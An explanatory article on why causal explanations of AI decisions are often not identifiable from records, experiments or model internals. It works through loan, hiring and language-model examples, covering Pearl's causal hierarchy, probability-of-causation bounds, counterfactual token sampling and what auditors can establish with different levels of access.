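# Identifiability limits of causal explanations of AI behaviour, and how stated assumptions let auditors test them

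## What a causal explanation of an AI system claims, and when evidence can settle it

A causal explanation of an AI system is a claim about what produced one of its outputs, such as a sentence, a diagnosis or a decision about a person. Unlike a description, it implies what would happen to the output if someone changed the named cause. Engineers use such explanations to repair systems. People harmed by an automated decision need them to contest it, and in some jurisdictions may have a legal right to an explanation.

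An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions together leave only one answer to the question. Often they leave several. This problem is older than AI and also occurs in epidemic statistics. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that the same count of reported cases can reflect many infections with few detected, or few infections with most detected. The two explanations support different responses to the epidemic.

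### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network and refuses every application that scores below 60. For simplicity, the network computes the score as 50 plus income minus twice the debt, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 14 scores 52, so the bank refuses the application.

Why did the bank refuse? The question can mean at least three things.

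- Which inputs moved the score? Debt took off 28 points. With debts of 10 on the form the score would have been 60, enough for the loan. Anyone who can run the network again with a different number in the debt field can check this.
- Which internal computation produced the score? The network might weigh debt directly. It might instead work out income minus debt first and then subtract debt a second time. Both routes give the same score for every applicant, so the evidence has to come from the values inside the network while it runs.
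- Which social process made the inputs what they are? Perhaps low pay forced the applicant to borrow. Perhaps years of unstable work kept the income down and also ran up the debts. The evidence here concerns jobs, wages and lending, and no amount of time spent with the network will supply it.

*Position* (Karimi, 2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, similarly separates questions about data, about a model and about a single decision. In this scheme, an auditor who asks why most successful applicants are men is asking about the world, while an applicant who asks how to reverse a loan rejection is asking about a decision. The answer to the applicant's question also depends on the world, though, because people cannot change one thing about their lives without affecting others. Somebody who earns more, for example, may also borrow less.

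### The terms, applied to the loan

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable comes out of its causes and of noise, where noise stands for everything the equations leave out. Here is one for the loan, on the theory that low pay leads to borrowing:

debt = 26 − 0.5 × income + noise

score = 50 + income − 2 × debt

The causal graph is the same model drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from income to debt, from income to score, and from debt to score. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

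A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Working one out takes three steps. First, we infer from the applicant's records that the noise must be 3, since 26 − 15 + 3 gives the debt of 14. Second, we change income from 30 to 34. Third, we use the equations to recalculate the debt, which falls to 12, and the score, which rises to 60, so the bank lends. Changing the income field to 34 but leaving the debt at 14 would instead give a score of 56 and another refusal.

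Now take the theory of unstable work. Let a hidden variable, steadiness of past employment, determine both income and debt:

income = steadiness

debt = 26 − 0.5 × steadiness + noise

This graph has no arrow from income to debt. If steadiness is distributed across the population as income is, the new equations generate the same applications in the same proportions, with the same scores. But if a pay rise took this applicant's income from 30 to 34, the debt would stay at 14 and the score at 56, and the applicant would still be refused.

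An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if anyone could compute it without error. An equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on claims about the insides of language models, uses both terms to state what identifiability requires. In the loan example, the low-pay model and the unstable-work model belong to one equivalence class for someone who has only the application records and the network. The score for a form that reads 34 and 14 is 56 under either model, so that estimand is identifiable. With the same records and network, the score the applicant would have had after really earning 34 is not identifiable, because it is 60 under the low-pay model and 56 under the unstable-work model.

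An identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to determine the causal answer, would settle it. The obvious candidate is that nothing outside the records drives both income and debt, and that debt does not drive income. If we assume this and the form of the debt equation, the answer is 60. Good predictive performance cannot replace these assumptions, because the low-pay and unstable-work models would tie on every metric computed from the bank's records. *Position* (2026), which argues for disclosing identification assumptions in interpretability research, distinguishes a validation metric, which summarises the data under assumed conditions, from an identification assumption, which is a condition under which the causal claim follows.

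### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a conclusion at the next.

| Level | A question about the loan | A conclusion the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the bank refuse people with high debts more often? | In these records, high debt goes with refusal. |
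| Intervention | If the auditor sets the debt field to 10 on a batch of applications, how many more pass? | Changing that field raises approvals by a given amount on this batch. |
| Counterfactual | Would this applicant have got the loan with debts of 10 on the form? | Yes, with the rest of the form as it was: the score would have been 60. |

Debt and refusal can be associated even if a network ignores debt. The network might penalise certain postcodes where indebted applicants are more likely to live. To find out whether debt itself affects the decision, an auditor has to intervene by changing the debt field and leaving the postcode alone.

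Joshi and colleagues apply the same ladder to a language model that declines harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict the model's refusals from one layer's activations (the numbers its units produce as the model runs), then that layer contains information about refusal, but it does not necessarily compute the refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer has an effect under the conditions tested, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new ways of tricking the model.

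They also call counterfactual claims about such models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for individual neurons, since anyone with a deterministic network can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the result. The claim is more plausible for the concepts researchers attach to activations, such as honesty or politeness, because nobody can vary one of these in isolation without first knowing which activations make it up.

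### A network in full view that still needs explaining

Newcomers tend to find this next point odd. A trained network is itself a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations, its graph is the wiring of the computation, and the input takes the place of the noise. Whoever has the weights, the numbers fixed in training, has all the equations. They can set any neuron to any value and compute exactly what follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the resulting position as a paradox: observations are exact, experiments are perfectly repeatable, and understanding remains elusive. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a network.)

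A few million multiplications may completely describe how the bank's network reached 52, but a loan officer or a judge cannot use that description. They need a simpler account, such as "it subtracts debt from income, then penalises debt again", and more than one such account may fit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, adapted here to the bank. Two neurons, A and B, both switch on when an applicant's debt is high, and the network refuses the applicant if either is on. A researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the part of the network that carries out the refusal, and tests each candidate by switching off the neurons outside it. Neuron A alone, neuron B alone, and the two together each reproduce every decision.

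Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle which account is correct, because A and B play symmetric roles, but forcing each neuron on does. Forcing A on for an applicant with low debts makes the real network refuse, whereas the account based on B alone predicts an approval. Forcing B on likewise rules out the account based on A alone, leaving only the account with both neurons. Here the experimenter knew which neurons to force. In a large network, where backup pathways may operate on some inputs and not on others, finding the interventions that distinguish the candidate accounts is an open problem.

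Underspecification means that several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. For example, the bank's network may or may not compute income minus debt on its way to the score. Overdetermination means that several internal pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own, as with neurons A and B.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is one right account of a network. They argue that the network's learned internal structure contains its explanation, and that a good account matches the network step by step rather than only in its outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that explanations are models built for a purpose. The disagreement matters less to an auditor than it might appear, because even if a single true algorithm exists, the auditor still needs evidence to distinguish it from rival explanations.

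The auditor has much less information about the social process behind the inputs. Nobody has the equations that determined how schooling, wages and luck led to one person's debts. The form may leave out relevant variables, and nobody can go back and give the applicant a better job in their twenties to see how their debts would have changed.

Mukundan and colleagues work through a related case, a university that reads test scores as a measure of academic potential. Suppose performance at university, Y, depends on the test score X₁ with coefficient β₁ and on the quality of earlier schooling X₂ with coefficient β₂. An analyst who has no data on schooling and regresses Y on the test score alone obtains a slope b₁, which differs from β₁ by

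b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

If good schools raise test scores and also help students later on, both factors on the right are positive, and the estimate attributes part of the school's effect to the test score. The prediction can still be accurate, but the university would be wrong to treat a low score from a badly funded school as a sign of limited capacity to learn. The size of the error depends on β₂ and the covariance, and the analyst has data for neither.

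### Why more of the same data does not help

Non-identifiability looks a little like ordinary statistical uncertainty, but collecting more records of the same kind reduces only sampling error. The bank's estimate of the slope between income and debt will be rough with two hundred applications and very close to −0.5 with a million. But both the low-pay model and the unstable-work model imply a slope of −0.5, so the extra applications don't help the bank choose between them.

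*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists two other faults alongside estimation error and non-identifiability. The first is misspecification, where even the best available explanation fits badly. A straight line, for example, would fit badly if debt rose sharply below some level of income and was flat above it. The second is a mismatch between estimand and claim, where the analyst measures one thing and reports another. A bank would make this mistake if it measured how well debt predicts refusal and reported the result as how much debt causes refusal.

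When several models fit the data equally well, software tends to hide it. A fitting procedure with a built-in preference for simple models will return only one, and Mukundan and colleagues note that such a preference can select a model that the observations have not identified. They also note that a forecast can be identifiable when its explanation is not. For example, the bank may be able to predict defaults very well without knowing whether a rise in wages would reduce them.

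### What an auditor can get hold of

Which rivals an auditor can rule out depends heavily on access. There are four main kinds, and an audit may combine them.

- Records only. The auditor has past applications and decisions, perhaps with scores. This permits conclusions about association, for example that the bank approves one group less often than another. New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools call for historical data of this sort by default, as Cen and Alur (2024) describe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.
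- Queries. The auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, usually under the name of black-box access. This permits interventions on the inputs, and so answers to the question of which inputs moved the score.
- Internal values. With white-box access the auditor can read weights and activations and retrain the model. This permits interventions on neurons, and tests of one proposed circuit against another.
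- Training data and development records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this outside-the-box access. It permits checks on who is in the data, what the labels measure and what the developers told the system to optimise.

Training data without the trained model is limited evidence, because the same data can yield many different models, depending on architecture and training choices. Cen and Alur therefore conclude that an auditor needs at least to query the deployed system, since its answers are evidence about that system. Casper and colleagues stress that queries have limits too. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's outputs on them. In the loan example, queries can establish that debt took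 28 points off the applicant's score, but not how the network arrived at the deduction.

Some kinds of access only reduce the number of samples an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compared auditors who see only a model's decisions with auditors who also see the numbers behind them. For one model, an audit from decisions alone needed 2,349 samples on average, while an audit from logits (the raw values that the network converts into a score) needed 708, though the logit audit measures a proxy for the gap between groups in actual decisions. The extra access helps with sampling error but does not help the auditor learn why the groups differ.

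Poor records can leave an auditor unable to measure even an association. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to estimate disparities between groups, but they found that anonymising or trimming individual records could raise error rates enough to make the results unreliable. A bank that hands over its data in good faith can therefore still prevent a reliable audit.

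"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for limited access to a model's inner workings, such as some activations or output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but no model internals. A company that deploys another firm's model would typically have this kind of access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing evaluators' access and proposed three levels. They count time as part of access, and report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Searching for the interventions that separate rival circuits could easily take longer.

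Even an auditor with every kind of access on the list would not know why the applicant was in debt. Finding out would require evidence from outside the bank, such as employment histories or a study of how people's debts changed when their wages rose for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances.

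## Mathematical results: what observation and experiment leave open

### An accurate forecast and a hidden trait

Suppose an employer trains a system on staff records to predict who will stay in a job for two years, and its predictions are accurate. When the system gives an applicant a low chance of staying, the employer takes this as evidence that the applicant lacks diligence and rejects them. Mukundan and colleagues use a case like this to show why such records cannot support the claim about diligence, however accurate the predictions are.

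Let O stand for everything the employer records and Z for a trait it does not record, here diligence. Let p(o) be the distribution of the records, and let q(z | o) be a rule that gives the probability of diligence for somebody with record o. Multiplying the two gives a joint distribution of records and diligence:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

For each record, the probabilities of "diligent" and "not diligent" add up to one, so summing the joint distribution over z gives p(o), whichever rule we chose. Infinitely many rules therefore fit the records perfectly.

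Say that 60 of the last 100 employees stayed and 40 left. Here are three of the possible rules.

| Account | Stayed, diligent | Stayed, not diligent | Left, diligent | Left, not diligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent people tend to stay | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Diligence has no bearing on staying | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Diligent people leave for better jobs | 18 | 42 | 32 | 8 |

Under the first account, an employer who rejects likely leavers mostly excludes people who lack diligence, but under the third, 32 of the 40 people rejected are diligent. A system that predicted every departure correctly would be equally accurate under all three accounts.

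The same algebra applies to any hidden condition, including diseases that doctors diagnose every day, but doctors can defend restrictions on q. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, which leaves visible marks on the retina, so there is a biological reason to link a retinal photograph to the diagnosis. There is no comparable link between length of service and diligence, since people also leave over working conditions or because another firm offers more.

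A restriction can narrow the possible answers without leaving only one. If the employer could show that diligent people never leave within two years, none of those who left would be diligent. Any number of the 60 who stayed could still be diligent, so the share of diligent staff could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. The employer could also collect new evidence, such as managers' ratings, but would then have to justify what the ratings measure. Mukundan and colleagues point out that several indicators may agree only because they share the same bias.

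### One set of records, three causal stories

The difficulty remains even when the records contain every variable of interest. Suppose that, of 100 employees, 40 work long hours and have high ratings, 40 do neither, 10 work long hours but lack high ratings, and 10 have high ratings but don't work long hours. These counts could arise because long hours earn people high ratings, because managers give more work to the staff they rate highly, or because working in a busy department raises both.

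All three stories can produce exactly these numbers. In the first, a fair coin toss sets an employee's hours, and the rating then matches the hours four times out of five. In the second, the coin toss sets the rating, and the hours then match it, also four times out of five. In the third, each of 100 cards lists one employee's hours and rating, and a draw from the shuffled cards sets both values at once, so neither variable affects the other.

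The stories come apart when somebody intervenes.

| Intervention | Hours affect ratings | Ratings affect hours | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make everyone work long hours: share with high ratings | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Give everyone a high rating: share working long hours | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) use the equivalent of the pack of cards in a general proof in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A single hidden variable that determines all the observed variables can reproduce any dependence among them, with no causal arrows between them.

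Recording more variables sometimes narrows the choice of causal graph, because a graph can imply that two variables become independent once we know a third. But different graphs may imply the same independences. In another of their examples, X affects Z and Z affects Y in one graph, while Y affects Z and Z affects X in the other. Both graphs imply only that X and Y are independent given Z. If each link reverses the value 10% of the time, then when X is forced to 1, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases in the first graph and 50% in the second.

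Records can even make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it when they see high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. Resistance is a hidden confounder, a variable outside the records that affects both treatment and survival.

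An auditor also cannot treat a missing correlation as proof of no effect. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the records, with half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recovering. Treating everyone would raise recovery to 75%, because a quarter of patients recover only if treated, and none of them normally gets the treatment. Similarly, a feature of an application could be uncorrelated with approval in a lender's files, yet altering it could still change the decision.

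### What a perfect experiment can miss

It is natural to conclude that auditors should run experiments. They should, but some questions survive even a perfect one.

Let X be a field on a form that an auditor can set to 0 or 1, and let Y be the decision, with 1 for approval. Let U be another influence on the decision that the auditor can neither see nor control. X and U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In model 1, Y = U, so the decision does not depend on the field. In model 2, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match.

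| X | U | Y in model 1 | Y in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under either model, an auditor who only observes sees each combination of X and Y a quarter of the time, and an auditor who sets X to 0 or to 1 for everyone sees 50% approvals. No number of these trials will distinguish the two models.

Now consider an applicant with X = 0 and Y = 0. Both models imply that U = 0 for this applicant. If X had been 1, the applicant would still have been refused under model 1 but approved under model 2. The field affects no one in model 1, while in model 2 it changes every applicant's outcome, helping half and harming the other half, so the average does not change.

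Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example. A trial finds that a treatment has no effect on survival, and a particular patient takes it and dies. Under one model the patient would have died anyway, and under the other the patient would have lived without the treatment. The trial's result fits both models, so it can't establish whether the treatment is to blame for the death.

Being able to hold U fixed and run the same case twice would help. Whether two models can be told apart depends on the available tools, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet. An auditor can rerun a deterministic network on the identical case with one field changed, which would immediately distinguish the two models above. Nobody can do this with a patient, or with a loan officer who has already read the file.

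### The causal hierarchy theorem

The examples so far might be curiosities. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that they are typical.

The models considered here are all structural causal models over the same finite set of observed variables, where each variable has finitely many values and no variable affects itself through a loop. Two models agree at a level of Pearl's hierarchy (association, intervention or counterfactual) if every question at that level has the same answer under both. A higher level collapses to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. Evidence from the lower level would then be enough to answer every question at the higher one.

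According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. To define "measure zero", the proof groups together models that agree on every counterfactual question and treats each group as a point in a space of many dimensions. The exceptions take up no volume in this space, much as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The levels "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

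The word "almost" is needed only for the upper step, from intervention to counterfactual. Intervention never collapses to association, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. For the upper step, the proof takes two settings of the hidden noise that lead to different responses and swaps those responses in a small fraction of cases. Each response remains equally common, so the result of every experiment is unchanged, but the swap changes which responses go together in a single case.

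Experimental results can sometimes settle counterfactual questions. The technical-report version of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives a simple example in which X is a fair coin and Y copies X. An experiment shows that Y always equals X, which rules out any rival model in which some individuals respond differently. More generally, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that any fully deterministic model produces such a collapse of the counterfactual level into the experimental one.

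These exceptions matter more than "measure zero" suggests, because they include computers that people deliberately build to be predictable. A trained network that always returns the same output for the same input is one of them, so rerunning it can answer counterfactual questions about it. The theorem places much stronger limits on counterfactual claims about the people who produce the inputs.

The result also applies to simplified accounts of a network. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends it to pairs of models, one detailed and one simplified with coarser variables. For almost every detailed system that meets a condition needed for the simplification to make sense, some simplified model matches it at one level but not at the next. The account of the bank's network based on neuron A alone failed in a similar way.

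Researchers sometimes defend an assumption by arguing that it excludes only a measure-zero part of the possible models. Faithfulness is a common example. It rules out causal effects that cancel each other exactly and so leave no correlation. The defence is weaker for engineered systems, because a developer who tunes a model until two groups have equal approval rates may produce such a cancellation on purpose.

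The theorem concerns whole levels, so it guarantees that some question stays open, but not that any particular question does. According to a footnote in the technical report, it is not a general impossibility result, because assumptions about the causal graph can allow conclusions about interventions from observations alone. Those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations.

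### What the data do settle: a range

Evidence that does not fix a single answer often still excludes many. In *Probabilities of Causation*, written in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out exactly how much it excludes for questions about individual cases.

Suppose a lender's staff read each application once and then decide whether to approve it. Some applications carry a badge showing that software has verified the applicant's income. In a randomised trial, staff approve 60% of applications with the badge and 40% without it. For what share of applicants does the badge turn a refusal into an approval?

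The answer is 20% if the badge never causes anyone to be refused a loan. But it could cause a refusal by drawing a reviewer's attention to a low income. There are four kinds of applicant, and the trial results are compatible with very different mixtures of them.

| Mixture | Approved either way | Approved only with the badge | Approved only without it | Refused either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge never hurts | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
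| Badge helps some, hurts others | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Badge matters to everyone | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In every row the first two columns add up to 60%, the approval rate with the badge, and the first and third add up to 40%, the rate without it. Write p₁ for the approval rate with the badge and p₀ for the rate without it. The share S whom the badge helps then satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ S ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

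which here gives a range from 20% to 60%. Tian and Pearl call S the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Their bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis could narrow them without further data or assumptions. For the two coin models, both rates are 50% and the range runs from 0 to 50%, with model 1 at one end and model 2 at the other.

The range matters to anyone who asks about their own case. In the trial, 60% of applicants without the badge were refused. The badge would have got the loan for at least a third of them and possibly all, so the probability that it would have helped a given refused applicant is between 33% and 100%. A larger trial would not narrow this range.

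If we assume that the badge never hurts an applicant (monotonicity), S is exactly 20% and the applicant's chance is exactly one third. Unlike many identification assumptions, this one has consequences that an auditor can check. Under monotonicity, 40% of applicants get the loan regardless, 40% are turned down regardless, and the remaining 20% get it only if they have the badge. In ordinary business, the overall approval rate must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, whatever the software's reasons for awarding badges, so a rate of 70% in the lender's files would show that the assumption is false.

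The files also tighten the bounds. The only people who can get a loan are the 40% whom staff approve without the badge and those who need the badge, so for 70% to succeed, at least 30% must need it. Since the helped outnumber the hurt by 20 percentage points, the badge must also hurt at least 10%. The files can lower the upper bound too. Suppose half the applicants have badges and staff approve 70% of each half. Anyone the badge helps must be either a successful applicant with a badge or an unsuccessful one without. These groups make up 35% and 15% of all applicants, so the badge can help at most 50%. The range for S narrows from 20–60% to 30–50%, with no assumption about how reviewers think.

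A check can fail because monotonicity is false or because the experiment and the records cover different populations. Tian and Pearl note that if monotonicity is beyond doubt, the same inequalities test whether the populations match. For example, an approval rate of 70% might mean that the trial took place in a bad month. Passing the check proves little, because a rate of 50% fits all three rows of the table.

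Combining records with an experiment can occasionally settle an individual case, as in Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. In ordinary life, where half the population chooses to take the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 1.4% of the whole population would die without the drug, and the non-users who died make up all of that 1.4%. So no user would have died without the drug, and the probability that it caused a user's death is 1. The trial alone suggests that the drug was probably not to blame, because it makes it look as if 14 of the 16 deaths would have happened anyway.

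This striking result depends on a small difference in the trial's death rate. One more death per 1,000 people without the drug, 15 instead of 14, would be just enough to account for every user who died, and the range would run from 0 to 100%. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers and set sampling error aside. In a real dispute, a difference of one death per thousand could easily be due to chance.

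The bounds use no knowledge of the causal graph. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the graph can tighten them by ruling out some of the mixtures. To judge whether a range is narrow enough for its intended use, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value that remains possible. For example, a lender who would keep the badge only if it helped at least 25% of applicants could not decide from the trial alone, but could justify keeping it once the files had raised the minimum to 30%.

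### What would the model have written?

The coin problem arises in practice when someone asks what a particular answer from a language model would have been if a sentence in the prompt had been different. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network deterministically computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software, the sampler, draws one at random.

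*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows that token probabilities do not determine the answer to a counterfactual question. Suppose a model advises a bank on loans and gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. Editing one sentence of the application changes these to 40% and 60%. Two different samplers, each drawing a number u between 0 and 1, can reproduce these probabilities exactly.

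- The fixed-order sampler outputs "Yes" when u is below the probability of "Yes".
- The likeliest-first sampler outputs the more probable word when u is below that word's probability, and the other word when it is not.

If u is 0.3, both samplers output "Yes" on the original application. On the edited one, the fixed-order sampler still outputs "Yes", because 0.3 is below 0.4, but the likeliest-first sampler outputs "No". Over all values of u, the edit turns "Yes" into "No" in 20% of cases with the fixed-order sampler and 60% with the likeliest-first sampler. These percentages are the lower and upper ends of the Tian-Pearl range.

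Chatzi and colleagues get a single answer by choosing one mechanism, the Gumbel-max sampler. It draws a separate random number for each possible next token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability, and outputs the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. To generate a counterfactual, the software edits the text, recomputes the probabilities with the network, and reuses the same random numbers, which only requires having stored the state of the random-number generator at each step.

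They favour this mechanism because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Let P be the original probabilities and P′ the probabilities after the edit. If the sampler originally chose token t, it cannot switch to another token s when

P′(t) / P(t) ≥ P′(s) / P(s)

Under this condition, the output changes from t to s only if t has become less likely relative to s. With only two possible words, this amounts to monotonicity, so if the probability of "Yes" rises from 60% to 70%, an original "Yes" stays "Yes". In the loan example, the condition gives 20%, the same as the fixed-order sampler.

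A test of the method used a short story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island and loses everything. Her name was changed to Maeve in the first sentence, and the model generated the rest again. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it followed the old text until the captain sighted the island, but the name change then led to a happy ending in which Maeve was reunited with a lost love.

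In a larger test, they took 2,000 questions from real chat logs, replaced a token in each answer, and regenerated the rest. For both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct, reusing the random numbers gave text closer to the original than drawing new ones. This shows the method works as designed, but not that it finds the right counterfactual, because a sampler built to favour the original tokens will produce similar text.

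In a test for bias, Llama generated census entries for 114 fictional people, and the researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the text that followed. Income stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men. The original entries didn't reveal this pattern, because the median income was identical for both sexes. The researchers also measured a path-specific effect, holding fixed occupation and the other attributes listed before income, and found the same tendency.

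The average change in income follows from the token probabilities, so it does not depend on the choice of sampler. The share of individuals whose income changes does depend on the sampler, for the same reason that the share of flipped loan decisions could be 20% or 60%. An auditor can therefore report the average without defending the Gumbel-max mechanism, but would need to defend it to claim how many people the model would have treated differently.

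The case for counterfactual stability has weaknesses. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that its suitability depends on the application and that it can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Common shortcuts that restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens can also break the stability guarantee. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model produced, so the method favours repeating that token before anyone examines the evidence.

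For a deployed system, though, the mechanism need not remain an assumption. The sampler is a program, and its developer can identify it and log the state of its random-number generator. An auditor with the model, the sampler and those logs can replay the answer with one sentence changed. Without the logs, the auditor has to infer the random numbers from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to sample random numbers that would have produced the observed text and reuse them after an intervention on the model. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so even an auditor who knows the mechanism may get several possible answers where a log would have given one.

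## What can be learned by querying a model from outside

Black-box access lets an auditor experiment by changing a model's inputs. The conclusions these experiments can support depend on which inputs the auditor tries and what question they want to answer.

### Two fields that always match

Suppose a bank's form records income twice, as the applicant declares it and as the employer reports it. The bank sends back any form on which the two figures differ, so they match in every record. A model trained on those records might use the declared income, the reported income or the average of the two. All three rules give the same score to every past applicant, and to every future applicant whose two figures match.

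An auditor can distinguish the rules with a query in which the two income figures differ. If declared income is 30 and reported income is 40, the rule that uses declared income works from 30, the rule that uses reported income works from 40, and the rule that averages them works from 35. But a model that takes the lower figure would also work from 30. To tell it from a model that uses declared income, the auditor would need another query with the figures swapped. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how many rival rules the auditor has thought of.

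The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* criticises causal abstraction, which maps a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm. Its example uses two inputs that are always equal. An explanation that attributes the output to the wrong input can pass the formal test for a valid abstraction, and the error shows up only when someone tries unequal inputs. A reply to the post generalises the problem by noting that, for any finite list of inputs on which an explanation holds, one can construct another model that matches the original on the whole list but differs on the next input. So the auditor also needs an assumption about untested inputs, for example that a small change in an input cannot cause a large change in the output.

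Another commenter suggested adding a condition to the explanation, such as "the model uses declared income, provided that the two figures match". The original poster replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct but might not describe the mechanism well. The difference may not matter to an applicant, but it would matter to a bank if its employer data feed failed and every reported income arrived as zero.

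Retraining a model can also change which inputs it relies on. If the bank trains the model twice from different random starting points, the two copies may be equally accurate even though one relies on declared income and the other on reported income. A ranking of inputs by importance must then change between the copies to be faithful to both, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear (they move together).

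### One known function, two attributions

Even an auditor who knows the model's formula can get conflicting answers about how much each input contributed. Suppose a hiring model has the formula f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant holds a certificate and x₂ is 1 if the applicant took the course that leads to it. Everyone who takes the course gets the certificate and nobody else does, so x₁ always equals x₂. Half of applicants took the course and hold the certificate.

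An applicant with both the certificate and the course scores 1, while the average score is 0.5. A feature attribution quantifies how much each input contributed to an output, so here it has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the certificate and the course. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much adding each input changes the expected output.

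To compute an expected output, we have to assume something about the inputs not yet added. We can draw them from the whole population, which breaks the link between course and certificate, or only from people who match the applicant on the inputs already added, which keeps the link.

| Inputs added so far | Expected output, link broken | Expected output, link kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
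| Certificate only | 1 | 1 |
| Course only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the link broken, adding the certificate always raises the expected output by 0.5 and adding the course never changes it, so the certificate's attribution is 0.5 and the course's is 0. With the link kept, whichever input comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each input's attribution is 0.25.

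This example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), with the certificate and course added here. The paper separates a person's actual characteristics from the values fed into the algorithm. Overwriting one of those values leaves the others unchanged, so the version with the link broken corresponds to an intervention on the inputs. It measures how much the value in this field moved the output. The version with the link kept measures association, meaning how much learning this value changes our forecast of the output, so it can give credit to a field that the model ignores.

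Janzing and colleagues conclude that attribution should break the link. The original justification for SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, treated keeping the link as the ideal and breaking it as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues warn that attempts to improve the approximation would therefore make the attributions worse. The matter is still not settled in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), for example, defines SHAP with the link kept.

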